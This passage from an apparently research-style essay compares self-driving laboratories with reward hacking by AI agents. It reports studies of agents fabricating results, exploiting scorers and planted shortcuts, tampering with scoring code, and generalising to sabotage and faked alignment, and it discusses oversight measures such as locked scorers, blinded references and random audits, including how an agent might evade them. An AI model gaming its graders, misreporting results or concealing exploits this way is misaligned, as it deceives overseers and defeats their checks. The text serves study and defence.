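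The judge that applied the check also ran on GPT-6 Astra, which could have biased its grades. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the papers with another vendor's model. That model ranked the vendors in the same order but passed twice as many papers, so the figure of 114 depends a good deal on the judge.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A laboratory agent would make the same mistake if it reported the brightness measured for one recipe as the result for another. Misplaced numbers mislead the reader as invented ones do, but they need a different remedy. A program that checked only whether each number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the misplaced ones.

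Agents sometimes invent numbers. *PRBench* (2026), which asks agents to reproduce physics papers, describes a typical case. The agent writes a plausible simulation that crashes or runs too slowly, then fills the output file with hard-coded values or a fitted curve instead of finding the fault. The file has the right format, so it passes a quick check. Agents in a self-driving laboratory would have many occasions to do this, because pipettes jam and lamps fail.

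By contrast, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in two open-ended projects, based on a reading of every model call and all the code. The agents also gave up their more marketable claims when the results were negative. In a much larger trial, described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims. Two projects and a count of corrections don't outweigh 135 papers, but they make it hard to argue that full control always leads an agent to misreport.

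### Open-ended tasks and planted shortcuts

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exploit a scorer when nobody suggests it. Each of 17 language models had one attempt at each of 38 tasks. The instructions told the models to reach a passing score and neither invited nor forbade exploits. The models hacked the reward in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks, such as writing up a study, and in 2.9% of attempts at narrowly specified ones, such as speeding up a piece of code. Every model hacked the reward on at least three tasks.

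In one of the most frequently hacked tasks, the agent had to build the evaluation used to certify another model. Passing required a score of 0.75, but the model scored about 0.5 on an independent test. The scorer accepted whatever the agent's evaluation reported, and the supplied files included a prompt that leaked answers, a sampler that favored easy questions and a lenient grader. Every model that attempted the task built its own evaluation and graded itself with it. Much of the blame belongs to the setup, because the instructions asked for this and Huang and colleagues designed the task to be exploitable, but an agent could still have reported a score of about 0.5 and failed.

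The tenfold gap probably has more than one cause. Opportunity alone doesn't explain it, because agents could exploit the scorers in both kinds of task. In several open-ended tasks, the researchers' honest baseline fell well short of the passing score. If honest work passed the narrow tasks more often, part of the gap reflects difficulty. Difficulty also raised exploit rates in other benchmarks.

Huang and colleagues could date the first visible sign of an exploit in 51 runs, and the median sign appeared 71% of the way through the run. In about half of the 51, the sign followed something the agent had come across, such as exposed answers. Someone who watches only the start of a campaign would therefore miss most exploits.

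BaitBench puts the flaw in the data instead of the scorer, so it is a closer analogue of an instrument artifact. Prasad and colleagues built three prediction tasks in which a shortcut raises the public score but fails on hidden data. In one task, measurements from the same device appear in both the training set and the public test, so an agent can look up the device's typical value instead of predicting it. A model of film efficiency could similarly learn to recognize each batch of precursor solution, score well on films from those batches and fail on films from new ones.

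Seven agents took a shortcut in 57.1% of runs, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. An explicit warning against such shortcuts lowered the average by only 6.2 percentage points. Much of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took shortcuts slightly more often after the warning. Asking the agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no measurable difference.

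The overall rate includes runs without the warning, in which the instructions asked only for the best public score. An agent in those runs might reasonably have thought it was allowed to look up a device's average, which is a normal trick in prediction contests. Doing so is harder to excuse in the runs with the warning, where the rate was 54.0%.

### Acting on a model of the grader

Unlike nature, an AI scientist agent can cause the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. In this variant, the agent uses a model of its grader to predict what the instrument, scoring program or reviewer will accept, then chooses whatever it expects to score highest. A blind search has no such model, so it can exploit an artifact only after finding it by chance and receiving a high reading.

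The difference can be written as a condition that blind search meets:

P(next choice | past results, facts about the grader) = P(next choice | past results)

Here "past results" means the earlier conditions and their readings. A genetic algorithm's next choice depends on the grader only through these results. If an agent's choices change when only its information about the grader changes, the equation fails.

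An experiment could test whether agents are responding to the grader or to the stated goal. A laboratory could tell every agent that the goal is an efficient solar cell, then tell half of them that they will be scored on brightness and the other half that someone will build and test the cells. All of them would receive the same brightness readings during the search. If only the first group made rough, bright films, those agents would be responding to the grader. Both groups must be told the goal, because an agent that knows only that it is scored on brightness might sincerely conclude that people want bright films.

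Most existing evidence is weaker than this. An early exploit suggests more than blind search, because if one analysis in 1,000 exploits a flaw, a blind search has only a 0.3% chance of finding one in its first three tries. But the agent may be repeating a trick that earned rewards in training, without modeling the current grader. To separate habit from prediction, researchers would have to change the grader so that the usual trick fails and a new one works, tell the agent about the change, and see which trick it tries first.

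In the logs of BaitBench runs that both judges counted as hacks, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of cases. This rules out blind search for most of the agents, but it doesn't establish that they were trying to deceive anyone. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of its hacked runs, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer.

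The most telling evidence would be concealment, meaning effort that makes the exploit harder to notice without changing the reading. A search guided only by readings gains nothing from concealment. Observers would need the full record, including drafts and rejected options, to distinguish concealment from ordinary tidying. Huang and colleagues found that automated reviewers can miss exploits that resemble normal research choices, so a review that finds no exploit doesn't prove that nothing was hidden.

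An intermediate case comes from *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), in which agents used simulated instruments to work out the laws of simulated worlds. When old logs were visible, some agents tried to read them instead of running new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha decline to call this cheating, since old logs are relevant evidence for solving the problem. The agents acted purposefully and ruined the comparison between runs, but they didn't need any beliefs about how they would be graded to do so.

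A cloudiness check that works against a genetic algorithm this year should still work next year, but a check may become less useful against an agent that models its grader once the agent knows about it.

### Who should hold the measurement

One precaution is to keep the scoring code where the agent cannot change it. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested this on three machine-learning tasks. When agents could edit the scoring code and were asked only to improve the score, they tampered with the code in half of their runs. Scoring the results with an untouched outside copy stopped tampering from affecting any score, but the median run took 25% to 31% longer. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the full set of protections added only about 2% to the run time.

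These figures come from two small models, TinyLlama and Qwen. The rate of exactly one half is a little suspicious because each model ran under two versions of the agent, and one version may have edited the scorer every time while the other never did. The result is better evidence that the lock works than of how often current agents would need it.

Locking the scorer is not enough on its own. In scripted attacks, an agent that couldn't change the scorer could still train on the test data, and an agent that couldn't access the test data could still rewrite the scorer. Both attacks succeeded every time unless the two protections were used together. In a laboratory, locking the scoring code removes the agent's control over a, but a rough film still looks bright, so someone still has to build the cell to check the film.

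A person or separate program can hold reference samples, whose values are known, and mix them in with the agent's own samples under coded labels. If the agent loosens a fit and all readings rise by 10%, the reference readings rise too, and whoever holds the known values can detect the change. This works only if the agent cannot tell which samples are references and the same code processes every sample. Otherwise the agent could adjust the analysis for a preferred recipe without changing the reference readings.

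Fixing the analysis plan in advance limits the false positives that come from making 20 comparisons. If the plan names one comparison as decisive, the false-positive rate returns to 5%. If the laboratory wants all 20 to count, it can test each at the 0.25% significance level instead of 5%, which keeps the overall rate at or below 5% however the comparisons are correlated. The agent can still explore the data freely if it labels what it finds as exploratory and tests it on new films.

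Each number in the report should point to the run that produced it, since Alfaqeeh and colleagues' results suggest that output files alone aren't enough. This is practical at scale, as the agents in Maier's account kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Without such links, Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checking program could certify only about a quarter of claims. Of the 85 it certified, human readers could trace 78. Many of the claims it failed to certify were sound, so a missing certificate should only prompt a closer look.

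Dividing the work between agents also makes the logs easier to read. Rowstron and Chadha gave separate roles to the agents that proposed hypotheses, chose experiments and ran them, which often let them identify the step that had failed. But agents with separate tasks may still have the same incentives, and if they all run on the same model and share one score, they may also share blind spots.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski et al.) proposes perturbing the data to test whether an agent can distinguish signal from noise. A laboratory could shuffle the readings among the recipes and ask the agent to analyze them again. If the agent finds an equally convincing winning recipe in the shuffled data, it has not learned much from the real data.

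**Human review.** Reviewers cannot check everything, so they should spend most of their time on the highest readings, where lucky errors and artifacts are most common. For the top few recipes, they can open the raw spectra, see which films the agent excluded and have someone repeat the measurement. They should also check some results at random, because an agent that expects scrutiny only for record results could keep its inflated readings just below the record. If reviewers check a random 10% of all results and an agent has manipulated 20, there is an 88% chance that they will check at least one of the manipulated results.

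### When the assay itself is wrong

Denying the agent control over the measurement has a drawback, because agents are sometimes right about it. Under a strict lock, the contact-angle campaign in *La Agente Óptima* would have continued on bad readings, and the gaps that Wakabayashi and Ogawa's agent filled would have remained. In the drug example, an agent that noticed the cloudiness would still have to reward cloudy wells.

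A laboratory can keep most of this benefit by letting the agent propose changes to the analysis and having the custodian apply them. The custodian would run the revised analysis on all the stored raw data, not just the data for the leading recipe, and keep the old scores beside the new ones. A good revision should bring measurements of the reference samples closer to their known values, even if it lowers the agent's best result. The laboratory should be suspicious of a revision that raises the best result without making the reference measurements more accurate.

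The reliability of that test depends on the references. If they are all clear solutions, a sensible correction for cloudiness will not improve their readings, and a custodian might reject the correction. The agent should therefore be able to request new references or an independent measurement of a few disputed samples.

While an agent waits for approval to change an assay, the optimizer keeps choosing experiments using a reading that may be wrong. If a robot makes 50 films a day and the decision takes two days, this affects 100 films. The laboratory can rescore them later if it has kept the raw spectra, but it will already have made them from recipes chosen using the old assay. For a cheap and reversible campaign, it may be more sensible to let the agent change the assay immediately and have someone check the change before anyone relies on the result.

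## How good a model of reward hacking is a laboratory?

Some people who build self-driving laboratories see them as a cure for reward hacking, not an example of it. In their view, a language model may be able to flatter a human judge or tamper with a test, but neither tactic would make a furnace produce a better material. If no optimizer can game experimental results, a laboratory is a poor place to study reward hacking.

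### Nature as the training environment

Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, who led materials research at Google DeepMind, founded Periodic Labs in 2025 to train language models by reinforcement learning on the results of physical experiments. Fedus explains the reasoning in The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*. The original ChatGPT learned from a reward function fitted to human preferences, which favored friendly answers but could not detect incorrect mathematics. Developers later greatly improved rewards that check mathematics and code. Periodic wants to add a "physical reward function", in which the model proposes a material, a laboratory makes and measures it, and the result is the reward. The model can also run simulations, but the company will correct them against experiments.

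Çubuk adds that the laboratory can measure properties such as ductility, toughness and strength directly, and that this signal is "hard to hack" compared with other ways of training language models. Outsiders make stronger claims. Midha (2025), whose firm led the company's $300 million founding round, writes in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that anyone who predicts a material's properties and then makes the material will know "definitively" whether the prediction was right. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, writes that nature could return an "unambiguous verdict".

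Some loopholes do close when a laboratory has to make what a model proposes. Audible's *Automating Science* mentions a model that researchers trained to generate molecules with specified numbers of atoms, a goal that software could check. The model kept exploiting loopholes. If a laboratory had needed to synthesize the molecules, it would have failed to make any that cannot exist.

Lila Sciences, another company that trains language models on its own experiments, is more cautious about reward hacking. Lila's chief technology officer, Andy Beam, describes experiments as the ultimate version of a verifiable reward in Latent Space's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center* (2026). But he completely agrees with the host's worry that a model could hack the physical sciences in ways it can't hack computation.

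None of Beam's examples, however, involves a misleading instrument. Some models repeated their final answer over and over, which sometimes earned a higher reward for reasons the company doesn't fully understand. Others answered without running the experiment, and in cases that Lila could judge from earlier results, this was not always a bad strategy. The interview shows that someone who builds such laboratories takes the danger seriously, but not that a model has exploited an instrument at Lila.

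With the A-Lab dispute in mind, the host also asked how Lila knows its measurements are correct. Rafa Gómez-Bombarelli, its chief scientific officer for physical sciences, replied that AI-run science has to meet the same standard as any other. Beam said Lila records background conditions such as humidity and can quickly rerun an experiment. The records could explain a reading that went wrong on a humid day, and a rerun would expose a chance error that made a result look good, but neither would reveal an artifact caused by the recipe itself.

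This matters most for surprising results. Lila's best catalysts without platinum-group metals came from suggestions that an in-house specialist had considered stupid. Nothing suggests that those readings were wrong, but when no chemist would have tried a recipe, it is less likely that anyone has checked the instrument on similar samples.

### A measured objective and its two exceptions

Ding and colleagues make a more careful case for trusting experiments. They rank ways of checking a result in eight tiers, by how well a passing check establishes the claim and how hard it is to pass without being right. Proof checkers come first, executable tests second, and physical experiments and simulators third. A model's own judgment comes last. They argue that in laboratories that optimize a measured property, the objective itself serves as the check. If the model expects a film to conduct well but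 the instrument measures low conductivity, the laboratory discards the film.

They describe two exceptions as narrow but real: such a loop cannot certify that the measured proxy reflects the property scientists care about, or that a conclusion holds outside the range of conditions it searched.

The exception for proxies doesn't look narrow. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) gives an example from metal 3D printing, where a quick hardness test can stand in for tensile strength within one family of alloys. The test presses a small point into the surface, so it cannot detect hidden pores that would make the part break when pulled. An optimizer that adjusted the printing conditions for hardness could therefore produce hard, porous parts. Strength is one of the properties Çubuk lists. A laboratory could avoid this problem by pulling every sample apart, but that would be slower, and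 a laboratory that needs many results to train a model has a strong reason to prefer the quick test.

A reading can also be wrong about the very property it is supposed to measure. Suppose a laboratory wants a conductive film. It measures the sheet resistance R, and its software calculates the conductivity from R and the film's thickness t:

σ = 1/(R·t)

If the software assumes that every film is 100 nanometers thick, a 150-nanometer film of the same material will appear 1.5 times as conductive. The loop will discard films with poor readings, as Ding and colleagues expect, but it will keep some thick films only because their thickness inflates the readings. Measuring each film's thickness would solve the problem. Ding and colleagues note elsewhere that a laboratory can misidentify a material when its instruments cannot detect the distinguishing feature.

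### Nature, the instrument and the software

In a self-driving laboratory, the reward is a number derived from the material in several steps. The sample gives off a signal, a detector records it, and software converts it into an estimate of some property. Physical laws hold at every step, so any mistake is in the inference from signal to property, which people designed.

If a programming agent stores the expected answers instead of solving the problem, the computer still runs the tests exactly as written and correctly reports that they pass. Reward hacking can therefore happen in software even when the processor works correctly, just as it can happen in a laboratory even though every physical process follows the laws of nature.

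Periodic's first laboratory will mix and heat powders, as A-Lab does. Although A-Lab had real powders and real diffraction patterns, specialists disagreed for more than two years about what it had made. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes from that dispute that contact with the physical world does not remove the risk of misinterpretation. Correcting simulations against experiments is sensible, but it does not correct errors in the experiments.

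Çubuk claims only that a physical signal is hard to hack. That is probably true of a mature test used on familiar materials, especially compared with a reward model that learned from human preferences. It is less convincing for Periodic's main goal, a superconductor that works above about 135 kelvin, the record at ordinary pressure. A superconductor has no electrical resistance, but a short circuit between the two voltage contacts also makes the measured resistance zero. Physicists therefore also check, with an independent measurement, whether the material expels a magnetic field. Midha's claim of definitive knowledge is true only after such checks.

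### The analogy as an argument

If instruments can mislead an optimizer, the case for using laboratories as a model of reward hacking runs as follows:

1. A self-driving laboratory and a reward-hacking AI system both select on a proxy for what people want.
2. In both, the proxy's error depends on choices that the system controls.
3. In both, selection concentrates on candidates whose error is large and favorable.
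4. Findings about one therefore inform the other.

Self-driving laboratories and AI systems trained on a reward both select on a proxy, because people build them that way. This part of the comparison is secure, except for the few laboratories that measure exactly the property their designers want.

There is also good evidence that the system's choices affect the error. The textured perovskite film, for example, looked far brighter than the flat one mostly because light escaped from it more easily. In software, an agent that can edit its scoring code has even more direct control over the error.

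The claim that selection concentrates on the error is much better supported in software than in laboratories. The evolved radio and the noise-like laser pulses are clear physical cases, but the newer chemistry and biology laboratories have not yet produced one.

The simulated optical experiments of Xu and colleagues help explain when selection goes wrong. When agents saw only the score, telling them to raise it immediately, instead of asking for the next valid step, increased the share of false improvements from 23.6% to 39.0%. The failures also depended on what the score left out. In a laser beam-shaping task, the score could rise as light moved outside the intended area, because the score did not fully count stray light. In a 3D surface reconstruction task, coverage could increase without more valid depth measurements. Failures were less common in interferometry, which infers the phase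 of light from interference patterns, because a better fit to the patterns usually meant a better reconstruction. So the premise holds much better for some measurements than for others, and anyone who relies on it should specify the measurement.

If all three premises are true, laboratories and AI systems share a mechanism, and a finding that follows from that mechanism alone should transfer. But a finding that depends on what the optimizer is, or on how many trials it gets, needs separate evidence that it transfers.

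### What the optimizer learns

When a genetic algorithm or a Bayesian optimizer exploits an instrument, the damage stays within that campaign because the next campaign can start from scratch. But when a language model exploits its reward during training, the effects may carry over to unrelated tasks.

The main evidence for this is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat. It also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned with its developers' aims, although the training hadn't rewarded any of these behaviors. When asked to work on code for a safety-research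 project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but some of the misbehavior persisted when it acted as an agent.

SPINBOT's optimizer has nothing that could change in this way, so a campaign on a conventional self-driving laboratory can't reproduce or refute the result. This is the most important gap in the analogy, because the spread of bad behavior to other tasks is a large part of why AI researchers worry about reward hacking.

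If companies train language models on laboratory readings, as Periodic and Lila intend to do, an exploited instrument would be a hacked reward in the ordinary sense, not just an analogy for one. The model would not necessarily begin to misbehave more widely. In an Anthropic experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misbehavior, even though the model still cheated. How the model interpreted its behavior seems to have mattered more than the false reward itself. A model that favored rough films without knowing why they looked bright might learn only a bad recipe, while one that understood the artifact and used it anyway would be closer to the model in the Anthropic experiment. This is a guess based on experiments with code rather than laboratories.

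### Knowledge of the grader

A conventional optimizer also has no model of its grader, so it can't reproduce adversarial failure.

Some newer laboratories use a different kind of optimizer. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that reads the campaign's objective, interprets the signals from a chemical analysis, calculates the campaign's score and then chooses the next sample. It can also request a repeat measurement if it gives a reason. The surrounding software limits the agent to approved samples, a fixed budget and an approved analytical method, so it can't redesign the measurement, but it does help produce the score that guides its choices. Nothing in the description suggests that it has exploited this role. Still, while it was safe to say that SPINBOT had no model of its grader, it is no longer safe to assume this of laboratory optimizers in general.

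### Hundreds of trials instead of millions

Laboratory campaigns usually run hundreds or thousands of trials, whereas a software search can run millions. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, with biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) similarly argues that AI may make hypotheses abundant in all physical research, but accelerators still have limited beam time and someone still has to prepare the samples.

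Running fewer trials affects the two main kinds of failure very differently. The largest of 1,000 normally distributed errors averages 3.24 standard deviations, and the largest of a million averages 4.86. Because a thousand times as many trials makes the largest error only 1.5 times as large, a laboratory is a reasonable small-scale model of regressional failure.

A small search will usually miss a rare flaw. If one candidate in 100,000 has a large artifact, a random search of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including one, while a search of a million has a chance above 99.99%. A clean laboratory campaign is therefore weak evidence that a much larger software search would stay clean. An exploit found in the laboratory is stronger evidence that a larger search would find one too, because a flaw that a simple optimizer exploits within a few hundred trials was probably common or easy to reach.

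The gap in numbers may narrow, at least for some measurements. According to the notes to the Latent Space interview, Gómez-Bombarelli's team rebuilt a test of how much gas a material absorbs so that it runs about 2,500 times faster. Other limits are harder to change. Beam points out that nobody can make the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, work faster.

Laboratories also screen candidates by computer before making anything. If a simulation ranks a million materials and the robot makes the top 300, the search has already selected heavily for the simulation's errors. Measuring those 300 can correct many of these errors, but the search can select for the instrument's own errors only among those 300. Counting physical trials therefore understates the selection pressure on the simulation, but not on the instrument.

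### Measuring the true property afterwards

One clear advantage of laboratories as a test bed is that researchers can often measure the true property after the search, by a method the optimizer never used. For example, they can build the solar cell or pull the metal part until it breaks. Researchers who study reward hacking in a model that gives advice have no comparable way to measure whether the advice is good, and may have to rely on another opinion.

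Xu and colleagues moved fixed procedures from simulation to real hardware and compared the reconstructed surface with a scan from a separate laser instrument. Repeated laser scans varied by 1.2 micrometers, and the test required accuracy within 100 micrometers, so random error in the reference was too small to matter. The agent received no feedback from the hardware, so this part of the study could not show an agent exploiting a real instrument. The same setup would measure exploitation directly if the agent were connected to the hardware and the laser scan stayed hidden from it.

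A laboratory has this advantage only if it has a suitable reference. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a chamber for testing datasheet claims about electronic components. The chamber could not establish whether a barometer met its stated accuracy, because it contained only its own sensors, and two of them could agree and both be wrong. For 12 of the 23 claims it could not test, the chamber could not create the necessary condition or observe the necessary quantity.

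Some software tasks are also easier to check than any experiment. A proof checker's result is more conclusive than a diffractometer's and far cheaper to get, provided that the formal statement matches what people meant. Laboratories are the better test bed for proxies when the true property is physical and measurable but too expensive to measure every time. They also have flaws that nobody planted, such as rough films that scatter light. In benchmarks with planted shortcuts, researchers choose the flaw and may unintentionally choose one that agents find easily.

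### Which lessons transfer

| Lesson from laboratories | Transfer to reward hacking in software | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The best of many scores tends to overstate the true value | Very good | The score contains random error |
| Repeating a measurement leaves a systematic error in place | Very good | The error is the same each time |
| An independent measurement can expose what repeats miss | Good | The two checks fail for different reasons |
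| How soon or how often a search finds a flaw | Poor | The optimizer, the flaw and the number of trials are similar |
| Whether the system intends to deceive | None from conventional optimizers | The system can represent its grader and people's beliefs |

The statistics of selection transfer best because they don't depend on chemistry. A developer who trains 100 versions of a model and publishes the highest benchmark score has the same problem as a chemist who publishes the brightest of 100 films, and a fresh test of the winner is the right remedy for both. The size of the correction doesn't transfer because it depends on the noise in each developer's or chemist's own measurements, which they have to estimate.

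Replication also has almost the same limits for AI reward signals as for laboratory measurements. Running a flawed test suite ten times gives the same wrong answer each time. Averaging ten scores from a language-model judge reduces some of the randomness but does not remove a bias toward long answers.

Independent measurement transfers with more difficulty, because independence is harder to establish in software. An electrical test and an optical test of a solar cell rely on different physics, which is a good reason to expect different errors. Two language-model judges may have learned the same preferences from the same data. If each check misses a share m of bad results, and r is the correlation between their misses, both will miss a share

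m² + r·m·(1 − m)

When each check misses 10% of bad results (m = 10%) and the checks are independent, 1% of bad results get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, so the second check catches less than half of what the first missed. An AI developer who wants the full benefit of a second check should look for one of a different kind, such as running a program on new inputs instead of asking a second model to read the code.

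Showing an agent the results of separate checks, rather than one combined number, should also reduce reward hacking outside the laboratory. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the score rose without physical improvement in 39.5% of decisions when the agent saw only the score, 11.6% when it also saw its physical checks combined into one number, and 2.3% when it saw the checks separately. A developer could show a programming agent which requirements it has failed instead of a single pass rate. This would tell the agent what to fix but also reveal more about its grader, so the developer should keep another check hidden.

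Claims about intent don't transfer between conventional optimizers and language models. The evolved radio deceived nobody, but a language model that stores test answers may still be deceptive. Likewise, concealment by a language model isn't evidence of intent in the genetic algorithm that tuned a laser. When a language model runs the laboratory, it makes sense to ask about intent, but the evidence has to come from that model's own behavior.
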